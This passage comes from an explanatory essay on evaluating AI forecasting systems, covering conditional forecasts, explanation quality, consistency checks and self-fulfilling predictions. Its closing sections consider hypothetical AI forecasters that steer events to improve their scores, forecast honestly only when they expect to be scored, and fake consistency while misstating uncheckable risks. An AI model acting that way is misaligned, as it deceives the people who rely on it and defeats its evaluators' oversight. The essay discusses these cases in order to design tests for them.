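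Some of the confusion remained in July. In one written explanation, FutureSearch's system failed to assume the condition had been met. Bright Line Watch notes that the political scientists may have made the same mistake, but the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what causes what. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. They might win *because* it is already bad. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the vote, and the winner has no effect on it:

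| Economy before the election | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a recession afterwards, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 50% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% |

The correct conditional forecasts are a 37% chance of a recession if the Democrats win and 20% if they lose. An AI that gave these numbers would deserve an excellent score, but a voter would be wrong to conclude that electing Democrats causes the 17-point difference.

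The remedy is to make separate forecasts for weak and strong economies, and for every other factor that matters. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. Asking a human panel to forecast each one would be absurd, but asking an AI might only slightly increase the cost of running it. According to Alexander, at least one company does something like this, but no studies show how well it works.

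The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can measure the effect of a decision and compare it with the AI's forecast. They want to see how much worse AI does on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones. This approach assumes that the drop is similar in the game and in the real world. Alexander thinks it might be, but the correlation of 0.43 between simulated and real forecasting scores in *ForecastBench-Sim* is a reason for caution.

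Other questions have no verdict because of their wording. Open Philanthropy notes that people can judge a vague forecast if every reasonable interpretation gives the same answer. But when interpretations give different answers, more forecasting skill doesn't help. One question in Bright Line Watch's collection asked whether US regulators would approve a large merger after a payment to a group linked to the president. Metaculus annulled it because the wording misdescribed the regulators' roles and a verdict required information that wasn't public.

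### Can people judge an AI by its reasons?

When there is no outcome to check, people may read the AI's explanation and decide whether it makes sense. This works best when the explanation cites a fact that anyone can look up. Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that a senior US military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. Preseen's AI forecast 100% and FutureSearch's forecast 99%, because a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress soon after leaving active duty. Nearly all the human forecasters had missed this filing, though it was easy to verify. Once Bright Line Watch saw the AIs' explanations, Metaculus resolved the question as yes.

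But the systems were often too quick to say that something had already happened. In seven notable cases, they relied on past events that human forecasters had discounted. Two of these cases led Metaculus to resolve a question as yes, and one led it to annul a question. In the other four, Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. For example, Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state would no longer have a law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while Metaculus users gave it 3%. The political scientists didn't see the AI's explanations before forecasting, so the study can't show whether they improve human judgement.

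Judging the quality of an argument is much harder than checking a fact. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied more than 55,000 forecasts with written reasons from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. In the subset that people had rated, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, but 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length. Length was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

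A language model did better when it looked for sixty specific patterns of reasoning, such as oversimplification or the use of past frequencies. A score based on those patterns correlated at 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts. The score was better at spotting poor forecasters than at identifying the very best ones, which limits its use for verifying a superhuman AI. On a newer set of forecasts, human ratings of individual forecasts did about as well as the model's, so people aren't always as bad at judging forecasts as the older data suggest.

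People wrote all of those explanations, but a preference for length could matter even more for AI, which can easily write long ones. In Bright Line Watch's collection, Preseen's explanations averaged 1,513 words, FutureSearch's 404 and Mantic's 220. A reader who shared the tournament raters' preference for length would tend to favour Preseen, whether or not it was the most accurate.

Experiments show that people often follow AI advice, but they may do so without being able to judge it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people six forecasting questions. One group could consult an AI instructed to follow good forecasting practice, another could consult an AI instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

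Both kinds of advice improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. With one unusual question excluded, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%, but the researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data. The language models are now old, but the result still shows that people can benefit from an AI even when its reasoning is deliberately flawed, so improvement in their forecasts isn't good evidence that its reasoning is sound.

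Studies of other tasks are less encouraging:

- **Factual questions.** In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved toward a language model's guess, with no evidence that they became more accurate overall. Seeing arguments did help them when the guess was wrong. Among people who saw no arguments, 69% of answers were right, fewer than the model got right on its own.
- **Common sense.** *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to everyday questions were. AI-written arguments changed the ratings, and could make people more favourable to implausible answers.
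- **Advice from an unexplained algorithm.** *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people tended to stick to their existing views, and that their reaction depended on whether the advice confirmed those views. They got no feedback on how accurate the algorithm was, so they had little chance to learn how much to trust it.

None of these three studies is about forecasting, but a superhuman forecaster would be most valuable when it contradicted what people already believed, and people seem least able to weigh advice properly in those cases. An evaluator can avoid relying on people's impressions of the advice by randomly giving some human forecasters the AI's reasons and others only its probability, then scoring both groups on questions that resolve.

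### Forecasts that contradict each other

Contradictions are easier for people to detect than bad arguments. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give at least a 50% chance that Argentina survives the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, people can tell before the tournament that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

A trader could make a certain profit from such a mistake. Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, and will buy $1 contracts at those prices. The trader sells it one of each for $1.10 and later pays out $1 whether or not the candidate wins. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that a trader can make a certain profit from a set of probabilities exactly when no consistent probability distribution fits all of them.

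Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in forecasts by GPT-4. They counted a contradiction as serious if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, this means the probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%, which happened for 10.9% of pairs. Rewording a question caused serious contradictions 12.5% of the time. GPT-4 did worst on Bayes' rule, with serious contradictions 58.8% of the time. The rule requires the chance of A times the chance of B given A to equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B.

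Telling GPT-4 to also consider the opposite question reduced serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions to 2.9%. But contradictions between its answers to reworded questions rose to 17.3%, so the prompt improved results on one check without making the model more consistent in general.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee in Hanson's logarithmic market, described earlier. With forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite, the trader's best plan is to move them to about 45% and 55%. If the market pays $1 times the change in log score, the trader makes 1 cent whatever happens:

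- If the event happens, ln(0.45 ÷ 0.50) + ln(0.45 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.01.
- If it doesn't, ln(0.55 ÷ 0.50) + ln(0.55 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.01.

The corrected pair is certain to beat the original in total log score by the same amount as this profit. A contradiction of a given size yields more profit when the forecasts are near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its opposite also miss 100% by 10 points in total, but they offer a guaranteed profit of almost 6 cents.

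They then tested whether language models that contradicted themselves more also had worse Brier scores. They used questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and others that a language model wrote from news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the guaranteed profit predicted the Brier score perfectly.

| Consistency check | Correlation on Metaculus and Manifold questions | Correlation on news questions |
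|---|---|---|
| Chance of A × chance of B given A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Chances of A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Chance of "A or B" fits the chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional probabilities are promising because they predicted accuracy fairly well on both sets. But the study covered only eight language models with different prompts, and it left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%. Some of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. Their error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores on the two sets (0.55 and 0.38).

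When Paleka and colleagues automatically corrected a model's contradictions, the model became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Andrews describes a later study in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions also reduced its contradictions, although the researchers hadn't aimed for that. Consistency therefore seems to be partly a result of forecasting well, and improving consistency directly may only make it a worse indicator of forecasting ability.

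Newer models pass the simple checks more easily. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models in Prophet Arena correctly handled pairs of events that can't both happen and pairs where one event includes the other. The way researchers ask the questions also matters. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related questions from ForecastBench. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they usually found contradictions in more than half of the sets. When they asked the questions together, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

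An evaluator should put related questions in separate chats, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them, even if the first was a poor guess.

### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

An AI that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one for opposites. More ambitious errors can pass too. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning:

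| | Chance of winning | Chance of not winning | Average expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent AI | 90% | 10% | 0.57 |
| Inconsistent AI | 35% | 75% | 0.21 |

The inconsistent AI's forecasts add up to 110%, so a trader could make a guaranteed profit from them, but they are much more accurate than the consistent AI's. Andrews makes the same point about beliefs in general, which can be coherent and still be terrible.

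Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding faults. A serious contradiction shows that a forecaster has made a mistake, even if it is far better than people on average, but finding no contradictions is only weak evidence of skill. The checks can still help with distant questions, because evaluators don't have to wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks about events with deadlines up to 2028, which an evaluator can run today.

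### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far, the outcome has been an independent check on the forecast, but it may not be if people believe an AI and act on what it says. Suppose a trusted AI forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it gives a probability below 20%, depositors leave their money in, and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it gives one above 50%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance rises to 95%. Either 2% or 95% would be correct once published. An AI that always chose the higher number in such cases would be well calibrated and have a good expected Brier score of 0.05, while causing nearly all the failures it predicted.

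A forecaster that can influence events can also reduce the *p*(1 − *p*) part of the Brier score, which forecasters otherwise can't change. If an event has a 50% chance, the best expected score is 0.25. A forecaster that can push the chance to 95% can expect about 0.05, so an AI rewarded for accuracy could gain from making the world more predictable. Harford cites a similar warning from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to make them go there. This argument is about incentives, and Harford gives no data on whether AI forecasts have had such effects.

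A useful warning can worsen a forecaster's score. If an AI correctly gives a disease outbreak a 70% chance, and the government responds by cutting the chance to 10%, the AI's expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.45. Judged only by its record, the AI would seem to have become a worse forecaster once people started to benefit from its warnings.

Sealing the forecasts until the questions resolve prevents both problems, but then nobody can use the forecasts. An evaluator with many similar events could again publish a random half and seal the rest, but compare outcomes instead of price movements. If events given 70% happen 70% of the time when the forecast is sealed and 40% of the time when it is public, the difference is the effect of publication. Consistency checks don't detect this effect. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't account for cases where more than one forecast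 would be correct once people knew about it.

### What if an AI is accurate only where someone can check?

Developers train and select AI forecasters on questions that resolve, so the forecasters' skill may not extend to other questions. Success in one subject also doesn't guarantee success in another. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one within months. One surprise is weak evidence, but he says forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. Some of the experts he spoke to disagree that there is a problem.

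An AI could also mislead people deliberately, by forecasting honestly when it expects to be scored and distorting its answers when it doesn't. ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena score only questions that resolve, so their results can't show whether any system does this. An evaluator could test for this by asking questions that seem impossible to check but whose answers the evaluator secretly knows or will soon learn, such as the contents of an unpublished audit. If the AI did much worse on these than on equally difficult questions that were obviously part of a test, that would be a warning sign.

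Consistency checks offer limited protection. In the earlier example, an AI gave a 32% chance that a country would have a nuclear weapon by 2045, based on a 40% chance of uranium enrichment next year, and a 50% chance of a weapon if enrichment started and 20% if it didn't. Suppose the AI wants people to believe that the risk is only 5%. It can keep the honest 40%, which people will check next year, and change both of the other numbers to 5%. Its forecasts will then be consistent, and nobody will be able to show before 2045 that the 5% was wrong.
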